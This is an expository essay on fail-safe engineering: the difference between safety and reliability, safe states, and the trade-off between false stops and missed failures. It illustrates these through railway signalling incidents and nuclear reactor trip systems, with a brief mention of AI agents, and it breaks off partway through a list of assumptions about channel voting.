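# Fail-safe states: when a system can be safe without being reliable, and when it cannot

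## What safety, reliability and a safe state are

A fail-safe system is designed so that a failure puts it into a state where it does no harm. For most machines, that means stopping. A railway track circuit that loses its current turns the signal to red, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when its instruments detect trouble. Such machines can be safe even if their parts break fairly often, because a failure stops them and stopping hurts nobody. But an aircraft at cruising height will probably crash if its flight controls stop working, so the people on board depend on the controls working until it lands.

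A designer needs to know which of these positions they are in to decide how good the parts must be and whether to add an alarm that stops the machine at the least sign of trouble. The same question applies to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. Halting an agent halfway through a job may leave everything in order, or it may leave a half-finished change that does damage by itself. Comparing such cases requires a few engineering terms, which engineers do not entirely agree on.

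### Safety and reliability

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) shows why the conditions matter with the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes would not count as unreliable, because they did everything they were designed to do. A *failure* is a departure from a specified or assumed requirement, so without such a requirement there can be no failure.

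*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because some risk always remains. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) similarly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the definitions for its general standard IEC 61508. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) use a narrower definition in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. They follow the car industry's standard and count only injury to people, not damage to property.

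Safety engineers usually work on *hazards*, the states of a system that can lead to an accident, rather than directly on accidents, which usually also require some bad luck from outside the system. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994), a survey of how different engineering traditions treat dangerous computer systems, uses air traffic control as an example. The control system can keep aircraft apart, but it cannot rule out collisions by itself because it cannot make pilots alert or skilful. The hazard it must prevent is therefore two aircraft coming too close, which Rushby puts at about two miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

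Reliability is about whether a system meets its specification, while safety is about what happens to the people and things around it. Leveson concludes, "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

Leveson's best example against the claim that reliability is enough for safety is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As expected, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software engineers had understood that such signals would indicate a landing and wrote the software accordingly, so it shut down the descent engines early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their specifications, and making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, and she thinks such accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex.

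She makes the same claim about whole systems, using the example of a chemical plant that makes its product very reliably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. A defender of reliability can answer that if the requirements include "no toxic release", the leaking plant is not reliable. IEC's 1997 draft allows this, since a designer can specify a function by the behaviour to avoid and count that behaviour as a failure. Rushby reports a similar reply on behalf of the dependability tradition, which treats safety as one attribute of a system that delivers its service properly. The reply is that some requirements are real even though nobody wrote them down. But as Rushby admits, people may recognise the missing requirement only with hindsight, and a reliability figure calculated beforehand will not have included it.

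A system can be safe without being reliable, as a program that Rushby takes from Leveson shows. The program compares a plant's measurements (a reactor's, in the original) with their limits and shuts the plant down if certain combinations are out of bounds. A programmer would naturally begin with every measurement marked as normal and then mark the ones that exceed their limits. If the program stalls halfway, the measurements it never reached stay marked as normal, and the plant may keep running when it should stop. The safer version begins with every measurement marked as out of bounds and clears each one only after checking it, so a stall shuts the plant down. The program may stall just as often as before, which makes the plant unreliable but not dangerous.

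Safety and reliability can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Leveson sees the same conflict when a designer must choose whether a system should go to a safe state or continue its job at a greater risk of an accident.

Leveson's claim that reliability is not necessary for safety applies fully only to systems that have a safe state. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, observes that a nuclear plant can rely on shutdown as a primary safety measure, whereas shutting down an aircraft's systems is not always an option. In that case some function must continue, and safety depends on its reliability. Rushby uses the same distinction to separate two approaches. He finds the dependability approach, which stresses continued service, natural where normal service has no safe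 alternative, and calls aircraft flight control the quintessential example. Safety engineering, which stresses hazards, suits cases where particular events must be prevented, such as the accidental release of a weapon. Leveson's claim seems right about individual parts in any system, since a system with spares can lose some of them, but it is right about a whole system only if that system has a safe state.

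### Safe states, and systems that have to go on

IEC's 1997 draft defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". EUC stands for equipment under control, such as a press or boiler, as distinct from the electronics that control it. The definition is close to circular, but it does specify that the safe state is a state of the equipment. Whether it is safe for a computer to switch itself off therefore depends on what the machine does next.

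A note to the definition adds that the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one. In some situations, "a safe state exists only so long as the EUC is continuously controlled", and this control may be needed briefly or indefinitely. A parked train needs little more than its brakes to stay safe. A helicopter hovering over an empty field is harming nobody, but it depends on its engine and controls at every moment. It therefore matters both whether a system has a safe state and what must keep working for the system to stay there.

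Stolte and colleagues define a safe state even more broadly, as any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. By that definition, a sound aircraft in level flight is in a safe state. But the aircraft has no safe state in the narrower sense, which matters for comparing cases and is used from here on. In this sense, a safe state is one that a system can enter after a fault, and stay in without unacceptable risk, once the function in question has stopped.

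The taxonomy that Stolte and colleagues build on their definition sorts systems by what they do when faults occur. For a given combination of faults f, the system gets a value o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if it is in a safe state (in their broad sense) and still provides its specified function
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides that function
- o(f) = −1 otherwise

A system with the value 0 is *fail-safe* for those faults: it gives up its function and enters a well-defined, safe condition. A system with the value −1 is fail-unsafe. The paper divides systems with the value 1 by performance, meaning how well they do their job. If a system performs at least as well as one would expect of a fault-free system, it is *fail-operational*. If it performs worse, it is fail-degraded, and it is in *degraded operation*. The paper's example of degraded operation is a car engine in limp-home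 mode, which lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

Usage of "fail-operational" is looser elsewhere. Stolte and colleagues found that some automotive writers call a system fail-operational even if it maintains only a core function until the vehicle reaches a safe stop, while others require full function with no stop. Suppliers who use the term may therefore be promising a buyer different things.

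A part can make a larger system unsafe by entering its own safe state. In an electronic steering system with no mechanical link to the wheel, for example, two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from exerting any torque, so motor A taken alone is fail-safe. Whether the steering is safe then depends on motor B. If B can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B can supply somewhat less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is in degraded operation. If B is too weak even for that, the car has lost safe steering, even though motor A responded to its fault as designed.

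Each such label applies to a particular combination of faults. Engineers often write the labels as a sequence, such as "fail-op, fail-op, fail-safe", which Rushby quotes. Here the system must still work fully after each of the first two failures, but after the third it need only reach a safe state. A designer would have to know every combination of faults that could occur to give the whole system one label, and Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing this is hard.

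The IEC has been wary of "fail-safe" for a related reason. Its 1997 draft left the concept out because, although it may be useful for fairly simple devices with well-defined ways of failing, the standard had to cover far more complex equipment. The second edition, published in 2010 and still in force, makes no explicit use of the concept, but designers may apply it if they meet the other requirements. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027, and the IEC's 2025 draft of it adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software. The IEC's original reservation still applies, because a designer can promise that failures will end safely only for the failures that someone has thought of.

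### The program that does nothing

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the contrast, Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens when a program runs, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For traffic lights at a crossing, "the two roads never have green together" is a safety property, and "every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property.

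Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in 1985. They treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that comply with it. A property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can put right. For example, once both roads have had a green light at the same time, nothing that happens later can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that complies. However long the car has waited, the light can still turn green. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

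A program that does nothing satisfies every safety property in Lamport's informal sense, provided that it starts in an acceptable state, because nothing bad ever happens in it. It fails every requirement for something good that has not already happened. For example, traffic lights that stay red forever are perfectly safe but useless. Designers of fail-safe systems use this by giving up the good thing when something goes wrong, in order to be certain of avoiding the bad one.

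The argument holds only if nothing else changes when the program stops. An aircraft keeps moving when its control program stops, so the requirement that it stay upright applies to the program and the aircraft together, and a program that does nothing will violate it. Deadlines also make doing nothing a safety violation. "The controller corrects the aircraft's attitude eventually" is a liveness property, but "the controller corrects it within a tenth of a second" is formally a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. A system has no safe state when doing nothing is one of the bad things that can happen.

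### Silence and wrong output

A failed part may stop, or it may keep running and produce the wrong answer, which is usually harder to deal with. Rushby distinguishes several kinds of failure. In an omission failure, a part does not respond to an input. If it then does nothing more until someone restarts it, it has suffered a crash failure. A timing failure is a correct response outside the time allowed, and a response failure is a wrong value or a wrong change of state. Arbitrary failures, also called Byzantine failures, have no restrictions on how the faulty part behaves. It may even show different symptoms to different observers, so that two healthy parts have conflicting observations of it.

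Arbitrary failures are worse than silent ones mainly because they are much harder to detect. When an expected message doesn't arrive, a simple timer can raise the alarm. But a wrong number can look like a correct one, so detecting it requires checking whether the value is reasonable or computing it a second time and comparing the results.

A part that gives no output after a failure is not necessarily safe either. Many automotive writers call such a part *fail-silent*. Stolte and colleagues drop the term, partly because they doubt that a part can have no output at all, and partly because other writers do not distinguish it sharply from "fail-safe". If the rest of the system is designed to receive a continuous signal, the absence of that signal is also information, and the system will react to it in some way.

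The same hardware can tolerate more faults if the designer can rely on its parts to fail by going silent rather than by producing wrong output. Rushby compares two ways of organising four redundant units. If they are organised to cope with arbitrary failures, they can survive one fault of any kind, but two simple crashes will bring them down. If they are organised to cope only with crashes, they can survive three crashes, but a single arbitrary failure defeats them.

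Designers can make a system produce no output instead of wrong output by running two units side by side and cutting both off when they disagree. This is a small-scale move to a safe state, and it works as long as the units do not go wrong together in the same way. If each unit is wrong once in a thousand tries, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only once in a million. That calculation does not hold for a *common-cause failure*, where one cause disables several redundant parts at the same time. Software is especially vulnerable to such failures. Rushby cites several experiments in which separately written programs did not fail independently.

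### What a safe state is worth

A failure that leaves a system in a hazardous state, or unable to reach a safe one, is a *dangerous failure*. The fraction of failures that something catches and turns into a move to the safe state is the *coverage*. A move to the safe state when nothing called for it is a *false stop*. A simple formula relates these quantities to the rate of accidents. It is an illustration made for this text and has no authority beyond its arithmetic:

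A = λ[(1 − c)d + ch] + sh

Here A is the number of accidents per hour, λ is the number of failures per hour, and c is the coverage. The chance that an uncaught failure does harm is d, which is close to what Rushby calls danger, the probability that a hazard leads to an accident. The chance that a stop does harm is h, and s is the number of false stops per hour. The bracket covers the two possible outcomes of a failure. Either nothing catches it, with probability 1 − c, and it does harm with probability d, or the system stops, with probability c, and the stop does harm with probability h. The last term adds the accidents caused by false stops.

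Take a system that is not very reliable. It fails once in 1,000 hours, so λ = 10⁻³, or about once every six weeks of continuous running. Suppose that its protection catches all but one failure in 10,000 (c = 0.9999), that every uncaught failure causes an accident (d = 1), that only one stop in a million does harm (h = 10⁻⁶), and that there are no false stops (s = 0). Then

A = 10⁻³ × [0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000001] ≈ 10⁻³ × 0.000101 ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour

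A machine that breaks down every six weeks would therefore have about one accident in ten million hours, which is more than a thousand years of continuous running.

If every stop does harm, as it would if stopping meant falling out of the sky, then h = 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the bracket becomes 0.0001 + 0.9999 = 1, so A = λ. The accident rate now equals the failure rate, one every six weeks. Coverage no longer affects the result, because a failure the protection catches does as much harm as one it misses. To get back to 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, the designer needs a system that fails 10⁻⁷ times per hour, 10,000 times less often than the one that was good enough before.

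The IEC measures safety equipment according to the same division. For a protection system that rarely has to act, the target is a probability of dangerous failure each time it is needed. For equipment that must control a machine continuously to keep it safe, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The IEC's 2010 edition also limits what a designer may claim for a single system, to no better than 10⁻⁵ per demand in the rarely used case and 10⁻⁹ per hour in the continuous one. These limits reflect what the IEC thought achievable for relatively complex equipment. A designer can therefore claim only so much reliability, and a system without a safe state reaches that limit much sooner.

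The formula can understate the risk in several ways. It covers only accidents that begin with a failure or a false stop, which excludes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. It treats the coverage as independent of the failure, although a common cause may disable both the machine and its protection. It also uses a single value for h, although the harm of a stop may depend on when and where it happens. If the safe state needs continuous control, h also has to include the chance that control fails while the system is in that state.

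With false stops in the picture, it is no longer obvious that a more sensitive detector is a good thing. Suppose that an engineer adjusts the detector so that coverage rises by Δc, at the cost of Δs extra false stops per hour. The detector now catches λΔc more failures per hour. Each of them would have done harm with probability d and now does so with probability h, so each catch is worth d − h. Each extra false stop costs h. The change makes the system safer only if

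λΔc(d − h) > hΔs

One newly caught failure can offset at most (d − h)/h false stops. The table shows the results for the same system as before, with d = 1 and, for the accident rates, s = 0.

| Chance that a stop does harm (h) | Accidents per hour | Cut in the failure rate needed to match the top row | False stops that one newly caught failure can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | none | about 1,000,000 |
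| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | about 11 times | 999 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 990 times | 9 |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | about 10,000 times | 0 |

Suppose the engineer wants to raise coverage from 0.9999 to 0.99999. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the improved detector will catch an extra failure about once in eleven million hours. If stops are nearly harmless, as in the top row, the change makes the system safer even if the detector gives a false stop every twelve hours, though the operators will hate the interruptions. If one stop in ten does harm, the change improves safety only if the extra false stops happen less than once in about 1.2 million hours, or some 140 years.

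This dependence is easy to miss in the standard vocabulary. Under IEC 61508, as reproduced in a Schneider Electric manual, a failure that triggers the safety function when nothing called for it counts as a "safe failure". The manual also gives a measure of merit, the safe failure fraction, which is the rate of safe failures divided by the rate of all failures. By that definition, a manufacturer could improve the figure by building a device that gives more false stops. These stops are only a nuisance for a machine in the top row of the table, but each one is an accident for a machine in the bottom row.

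## Railway signalling: a system that stops when it fails

Railway signalling keeps trains from running into one another and from crossing points (the movable rails at a junction) that are in the wrong position. A train stopped at a red signal is safe from both dangers if the signal behind it is also red. Stopping therefore seldom hurts anyone, and h in the accident-rate formula is close to zero. Signal engineers call a failure that stops trains needlessly a *right-side failure*. A *wrong-side failure* lets a train proceed when it should stop. Engineers try to make almost every failure a right-side one.

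### The track circuit

Signals can keep trains apart only if something detects where the trains are. The usual detector is the track circuit, which in its simplest form works like this:

1. Insulating joints divide the rails into sections. A battery or other supply at one end of a section puts a voltage across the two rails.
2. Current runs along one rail to the far end, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch), and back along the other rail.
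3. The energised coil lifts a moving part, the armature, which closes a contact. The signal at the entrance to the section can show green only while that contact is closed.
4. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes this easier path and bypasses the relay.
5. The armature falls, the contact opens and the signal turns red.

A dead battery, a cut wire, a blown fuse or a rail broken right through also stops current reaching the relay, so the signal turns red as it would for a train. Flood water that connects the rails has the same effect. Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's main lines, therefore describes the track circuit as detecting the absence of a train (*Track circuits explained*, 2019). Current in the relay is evidence that the section is empty and the circuit is intact. If there is no current, the signalling treats the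 section as occupied.

This arrangement uses current all day to keep signals green. A designer who wanted to save power might do the reverse, and Hadaway (1967), in *Fail Safe*, drew such a circuit as an exercise. Hadaway, a signal engineer at London Transport, reportedly found it hard to draw because he kept adding fail-safe features out of habit. In his circuit, the track relay receives current only when a train is present, and the signal relay only when the signal has to show red. The circuit works until a wire breaks, after which the signal may show green with a train ahead.

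Yet Hadaway saw one merit in his bad circuit. If current leaks into it from another circuit, the signal turns red. In the normal arrangement, such a leak, called a *false feed*, can hold up a relay that should fall, and the signal then shows green when it should show red. So neither circuit is safe against every fault. Railways use the normal arrangement on the assumption that broken wires, blown fuses and failed supplies are much more common than false feeds.

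Railways have to deal with false feeds by other means. London Transport ran the two wires of each circuit together inside an earthed lead sheath. If the insulation failed, the live wire would touch either its partner or the sheath and blow a fuse, stopping the trains. Each circuit also had its own return wire, because a break in a shared return can send the current from one relay through several others.

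The track circuit can fail dangerously in another way. A train drops the relay only if its wheels make good electrical contact with the rails. Rust can prevent this. According to Network Rail, crushed leaves and ice can too, because they form an insulating layer. The relay may then stay up while a train is in the section. Hadaway lists mostly practical remedies, such as cleaning the rails, coating them with stainless steel, or running trains regularly over little-used connections.

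### Gravity, contacts and comparison

The relay's armature falls under its own weight, so it needs no power supply to move to the safe state. Older signals with a moving arm also used gravity. In one British type, the arm pointed upwards for "clear" and fell to the horizontal "danger" position if its wire broke. In another, the arm pointed downwards for "clear", so a counterweight had to raise it to "danger". Hadaway thought this type was worse because a broken rod could disconnect the counterweight. A colleague, A. A. Cardani, objected that a heavy casting on the arm would still return it to "danger". Hadaway replied that the casting could crack and fall off. He agreed that this was highly improbable, but it showed that one fail-safe design could be safer than another.

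A surge of current can weld two metal contacts together, and gravity then cannot open the circuit when the coil loses its supply. British engineers made one contact of carbon and the other usually of silver, because carbon does not melt and fuse as metals do. Ten months later, Oehler (1967), in *Continental Practice and Policy on Fail Safe*, told the same institution how Swiss railways solved the problem. Oehler worked for a Swiss signalling manufacturer whose relays used silver for both contacts, and he showed a photograph of a British-style relay in which lightning had welded a carbon contact to a silver one.

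Swiss engineers relied mainly on checking. A rigid link joined all the contacts of a relay, so if one of them welded shut, the contact that proved the relay had fallen could not close. The next step in the circuit could not begin without that proof. J. P. Coley, who had studied such relays under Oehler, said that this made them safer than the British ones, and that even a cheap, almost "shoddy" relay would do. Oehler disagreed with the last point. He said that when every fault stops the trains, the parts have to be as reliable as possible for the sake of the service.

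Oehler's general rule was that a failure may result only in a prohibition, never in a permission. He added that the failure must also alert the staff by withholding a permission they would otherwise get. Suppose a train passes signal B and the track relay beyond it sticks, so B stays green behind the train. The circuit for signal A, the one before B, allows a green only after B has returned to red. A therefore stays red, the following train waits there, and somebody comes to find out why.

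An unnoticed fault is dangerous because a second fault can combine with it. London Transport's new Victoria Line faced this danger because its trains would drive themselves, and drivers and signalmen would no longer be watching the line. Hadaway and his colleagues replaced each single relay with two and ran each circuit through contacts on both, so the circuit opened if either relay fell. If one relay stuck, the other still protected the train and an alarm sounded in the control room.

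The benefit depends heavily on the alarm. This illustration assumes that each relay sticks once in a million hours, independently of the other. If staff replace a stuck relay within ten hours, the rate at which both are stuck together is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁶ × 10) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. If staff discovered the fault only at the five-yearly overhaul, the relay would stay stuck for two and a half years on average, or about 22,000 hours. The rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some 2,000 times higher.

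The second relay also makes right-side failures more common, because the circuit now contains twice as many contacts that can fail to close. Wiring the contacts in parallel instead of in series would have reduced right-side failures but made wrong-side failures more likely.

Electronic parts cannot rely on gravity to return them to a safe state. Oehler explained that a damaged electronic component can take on any resistance, and that some memory circuits restart in an arbitrary state after a power cut. One remedy he described, also covered in the previous section, is to run two systems side by side and compare their intermediate and final results. Computer interlockings, which decide which routes and signals may be set together, do this with processors and allow a green signal only if the processors agree.

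Comparison is expensive, and sometimes a designer can make a single device test itself instead. Oehler's example was an axle counter, which counts a train's axles as they enter and leave a section of track. A defective counting stage could lose eight axles of a twelve-axle train, so the counter would return to zero with part of the train still inside. To detect such a fault, the device takes one artificial step backwards from 0 to 255 when it reaches zero, then one forwards again. These steps should make every element switch both ways, and the section is treated as clear only if every element does.

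### The argument about "fail-safe"

Signal engineers had used the term for years without agreeing on a definition. Hadaway proposed defining it as a design quality of the equipment and the system around it that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic". Lieutenant-Colonel McNaughton, one of the government's railway inspectors, wanted "safety" changed to "an acceptable standard of safety", because even inspectors could not demand absolute safety.

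Cardani thought that "acceptable" would cover any arrangement that was reliable enough, including one that just had plenty of spares. He preferred "fail to safety", meaning a design in which a failure is as likely as possible to leave the system in its least unsafe condition. The designer would still have to list the dangerous ways the system could fail and judge whether each was too likely. This seems the most useful of the proposals, because it describes something an engineer can do to a circuit and does not promise that the result is safe.

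H. H. Ogilvy, who was working on new train-control systems, went further. He argued that if the chance of a wrong-side failure can be reduced but never eliminated, engineers should calculate it and state it as a figure, such as one in a million or one in ten million. Hadaway distrusted such figures because published failure rates came from computers and missiles with an expected life of perhaps 1,000 hours, while signalling had to last 30 or 40 years amid vibration, dirt and changing weather. By the time a railway had collected its own figures, the design would be out of date.

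He also asked what an engineer should do when the "so-precisely-calculated and appointed day" of the accident arrived. R. A. Hope, the journalist whose article had prompted the question, suggested going on holiday. The question is mistaken because an average accident rate does not predict the date of an accident. Engineers who rely on judgement also accept some accident rate, though they do not state it.

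But Hadaway had a good point about the data. McNaughton described a recent derailment near St Helens in which points had moved under a train. The most likely explanation was that a battery cell had a hairline crack, a cable had a poor joint, and a long screw had gone through a cable box and frayed the insulation of two wires, which a passing train then shook into contact. The equipment had an accepted fail-safe design, and tables of component failure rates would not have included damage caused by such a screw.

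### How many failures are dangerous

Network Rail recorded 2,936 signal failures in Great Britain in 2023–24, according to a government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The total does not separate failures that stopped trains from those that wrongly let them go, known as wrong-side failures. *Asset integrity*, from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, describes wrong-side failures as a continuing concern but gives no count.

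The railway inspectorate began recording reported wrong-side failures in 1990, and a minister gave Parliament the first totals in an answer printed in Hansard, its official record.

| Reported wrong-side signal failures | 1990 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| British Rail | 1,298 | 698 |
| London Underground | 0 | 4 |
| Of the total, position light signals | 847 | 277 |
| Of the total, all other signals | 451 | 425 |
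| Of the total, led to reportable accidents | 1 | 5 |

The minister credited the fall largely to a quality campaign at British Rail. Nearly all of the fall was in position light signals, which are mostly in yards and sidings where trains move slowly. The fourth row of the table subtracts these, and the number for the remaining signals, which include those that protect passenger trains at speed, hardly changed.

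About one in 1,300 of these failures led to a reportable accident in 1990, and about one in 140 in 1991–92, though with so few accidents the difference may be chance. A false green causes a collision only if something is in the train's path and the driver does not see it in time. The worked example in the previous section assumed that every uncaught failure caused an accident, which is far too pessimistic for a railway signal.

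Hadaway quotes figures for American railroads in 1965, which list 28,082 failures that needlessly restricted trains and 52 that gave a false "proceed", a ratio of about 540 to one. Hadaway put the ratio at about 4,600 to one, which his figures do not support, and concluded that London Transport should expect a wrong-side failure about every nine years. With the corrected ratio, his method gives about one a year.

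Even 540 to one may overstate how safely the equipment fails, because a right-side failure stops trains and so gets reported, while a false green may go unreported if no driver notices anything odd.

### Clapham Junction and the Cambrian line

In December 1988 a driver approaching Clapham Junction in London received a "proceed" signal that should have been red. The train hit the one in front, and 35 people died. *Summary of learning* (2023), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), attributes the false signal to a resignalling project. Workers had left a disused wire loose and uninsulated close to other circuitry, and it eventually touched that circuitry, connecting circuits that should have been separate. Hadaway had called this kind of fault less likely, and a closed circuit does not by itself protect against it.

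The public inquiry led to major changes in how the industry designs, installs and tests signalling, but RAIB has nevertheless investigated six incidents in which people misapplied those standards or tests. At London Waterloo in 2017, engineers had left temporary test wiring in place, and a set of points sent a passenger train into a stationary engineering train. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, a replacement machine for moving points, installed in 2020, contained electrical connections that should have been removed. Nine months later, in April 2021, the points diverted an empty train, which derailed at about 33 mph, according to RAIB's *Report 10/2022* (2022).

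In October 2022 two trains entered the same signal section at South Wingfield in Derbyshire. According to RSSB, work on the track the night before had left wires crossed. Network Rail's *Multiple trains in a signal section* (2022) reports that staff had not done the required signal testing. In RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023), the chief inspector, Andrew Hall, compared the incident with Clapham, Waterloo and Dalwhinnie. In every case somebody had introduced a wiring fault and later tests had missed it.

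These accidents did not start with a worn-out part, and the relays and point machines may have worked exactly as designed, but with the wrong wires attached. Fail-safe design handles the ways in which parts normally break, but the people who install and repair the equipment can make connections that its designers ruled out. Right-side failures therefore carry some risk, because after each one somebody has to open a cabinet and change something.

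B. Reynolds of British Railways gave an example in the discussion of Oehler's paper. During trials of an electronic train detector, the cold at night put it out of tune, and it reported a train where there was none. This was a safe failure, but a passing technician retuned the detector. After the temperature rose the next day, a real vehicle on the track brought it back into tune, and it reported the line clear.

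On the Cambrian line in Wales, a signalling computer sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio. On 20 October 2017, after restarting automatically, it did not send the temporary speed restrictions. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that four trains ran without them. One approached a level crossing well above the reduced speed needed to give people using it enough warning.

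A display could have alerted the staff, but a single point of failure in the software affected both the loading of the restrictions and the display. Another project with the same kind of system had already made a design change that reduced the problem. Network Rail and the independent safety assessor did not know about the change, and nobody had made it on the Cambrian line.

A track circuit stops the train when information is lost, but on the Cambrian line a missing speed restriction looked the same as no restriction, so losing the data allowed trains to go faster. In that respect the software resembled Hadaway's power-saving circuit. A design that followed the usual railway principle would have held trains until it received confirmation that the list of restrictions was complete, even if the list was empty.

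### What a stop costs

Without other equipment, a train stops at a red signal only if the driver sees it and brakes. RSSB recorded 306 cases of trains passing signals at danger in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before. Because of this reliance on the driver, Hadaway considered only a *trainstop*, or something equivalent, fully fail-safe. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that rises when the signal is red and trips the brakes of any train that passes it.

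Ogilvy asked Oehler why railways paid for near-perfect equipment when a driver might pass one red signal in 25 years, a failure rate he put at about one in 10,000. Oehler answered that people stop checking a machine once they rely on it, so the machine has to be much safer than they are.

A railway reaches its safe state only if the brakes work, and the brakes also need the wheels to grip the rails. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, a train that should have stopped in a passing loop slid through it and collided head-on with another train on the single line. One passenger died. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) attributes the accident to slippery rails, the speed of approach and equipment that failed to put sand on the rails.

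After a right-side failure, staff can get trains moving again by authorising drivers to pass the failed signal. Network Rail says that trains must then run at reduced speed in case there is an obstruction. Swiss railways had a signal for this, a slanting row of yellow lamps that told the driver to proceed slowly and be ready to stop. But people are then doing the equipment's usual work, and they make mistakes that it would have prevented.

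A. R. Brown, another speaker in the discussion of Oehler's paper, said that incidents happened when staff had to take over after a failure. He described a line on which engineers had added complex circuits to a warning system to rule out wrong-side failures. The circuits then failed more often, and each failure put the staff back in charge. He argued that past a certain point, extra protection could make the railway more dangerous.

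At Hockham Road, a level crossing in Norfolk, red and green lights showed road users whether it was safe to cross. Network Rail was not satisfied with the evidence that the software was safe, so it switched the lights off while it had the system improved. Users then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. In April 2016 a train hit a tractor there and seriously injured the person using the crossing. RAIB counted the switch-off as a factor in the collision. Whether it is safer to turn off a doubtful safety device depends on what replaces it.

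A long stop brings other dangers. If a crowded train is stuck between stations without heat, ventilation or information, some passengers may climb out onto a line where other trains are moving and a rail may be live.

Stopping trains can also do harm away from the railway. Hope told Hadaway that a system that stopped everything too readily would drive passengers onto the roads, and Hadaway answered that railways should stop charging fares. In Hadaway's table for 1964, British railways had 0.22 passenger deaths per billion passenger miles, and private cars and taxis had 12.6. At those rates, each billion passenger miles that moved from rail to car would have led to about 12 more deaths.

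Fire in a tunnel is the clearest case in which a train may be safer moving. If the driver stops, passengers have to walk through smoke along a narrow, dark tunnel, and firefighters may have to travel far to reach them. If the train can still run, it may be better to continue to the next station or into the open, where people can leave quickly and the smoke can disperse. A controller may tell the driver to keep going. Until the train gets there, the passengers depend on its motors working and the signals ahead staying green. If the fire burned through the signalling cables, the signals would turn red, as their designers intended, and could hold the train in the tunnel.

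## Reactor trips: missed shutdowns, false shutdowns and the heat that remains

The protection system of a nuclear reactor follows the same principle as a track circuit. It needs electric power to keep the reactor running, and if the power fails, the reactor shuts down. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a *trip* or *scram*. It ends the chain reaction, in which neutrons from splitting atoms go on to split others. But a tripped reactor still produces heat, which must be removed.

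Many design choices make missed shutdowns rarer but false ones more common, or the reverse.

### From the sensor to the control rods

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, an automatic trip works like this:

1. Several separate sets of instruments, called channels, measure quantities such as the neutron level, the coolant pressure and the water level in the steam generators, which take heat from the coolant.
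2. Each channel compares its reading with a *set point*, a limit that engineers derive from a safety analysis. If the reading passes the limit, the channel votes for a trip.
3. Logic circuits count the votes. If enough channels agree, the circuits cut the supply to a coil in each of the trip breakers, which are large switches.
4. The breakers open and cut the power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods. The breakers are in series, so it is enough for one of them to open.
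5. The rods fall into the core under their own weight and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction.

In a boiling-water reactor the control rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. Pressurized water drives them up instead, and the valves that hold the water back need electricity to stay shut.

A falling rod still has to fit into its channel. According to *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fuel assemblies became distorted at plants that kept fuel in the core for longer, and some rods went in slowly or stopped partway. At Three Mile Island in 1997, deposits had narrowed the clearances around the rods, and 8 of 61 fell more slowly than normal. One slow rod does little harm. In *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995*, Eide, Calley and colleagues (1999)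 studied reactors with 40 to 60 rods and assumed that a trip fails if ten or more do not go in.

Software can also start from the safe state. In the program described earlier, every measurement counts as "tripped" until the program clears it, so a stall shuts the plant down. Rushby calls this a lock-in because it holds the system in a safe configuration by default. The program also needs a watchdog timer, a separate clock that interrupts the processor when the program gets stuck, because a stalled program might otherwise never pass its marks to the shutdown logic. The program must also mark everything as tripped again at the start of each cycle, or a stall will leave the previous cycle's clearances in place. The method protects only against stalls, so a program with the wrong set point will still clear a dangerous reading.

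### How many channels should agree

A designer with several channels has to decide how many votes should trip the reactor. Engineers write the rule as "one-out-of-two", "two-out-of-three" and so on. The effect of each rule follows from a few assumptions, which here are round numbers chosen for illustration:

- Each channel suffers a dangerous failure, after which it cannot vote for a trip, at a rate D of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
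- Nothing reveals a dangerous failure until a yearly test, so the interval T between tests is 8,760 hours.
- Each channel gives a false signal at a rate F of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in eleven years.
- Staff notice a false signal at once and repair the channel in r = 8 hours.

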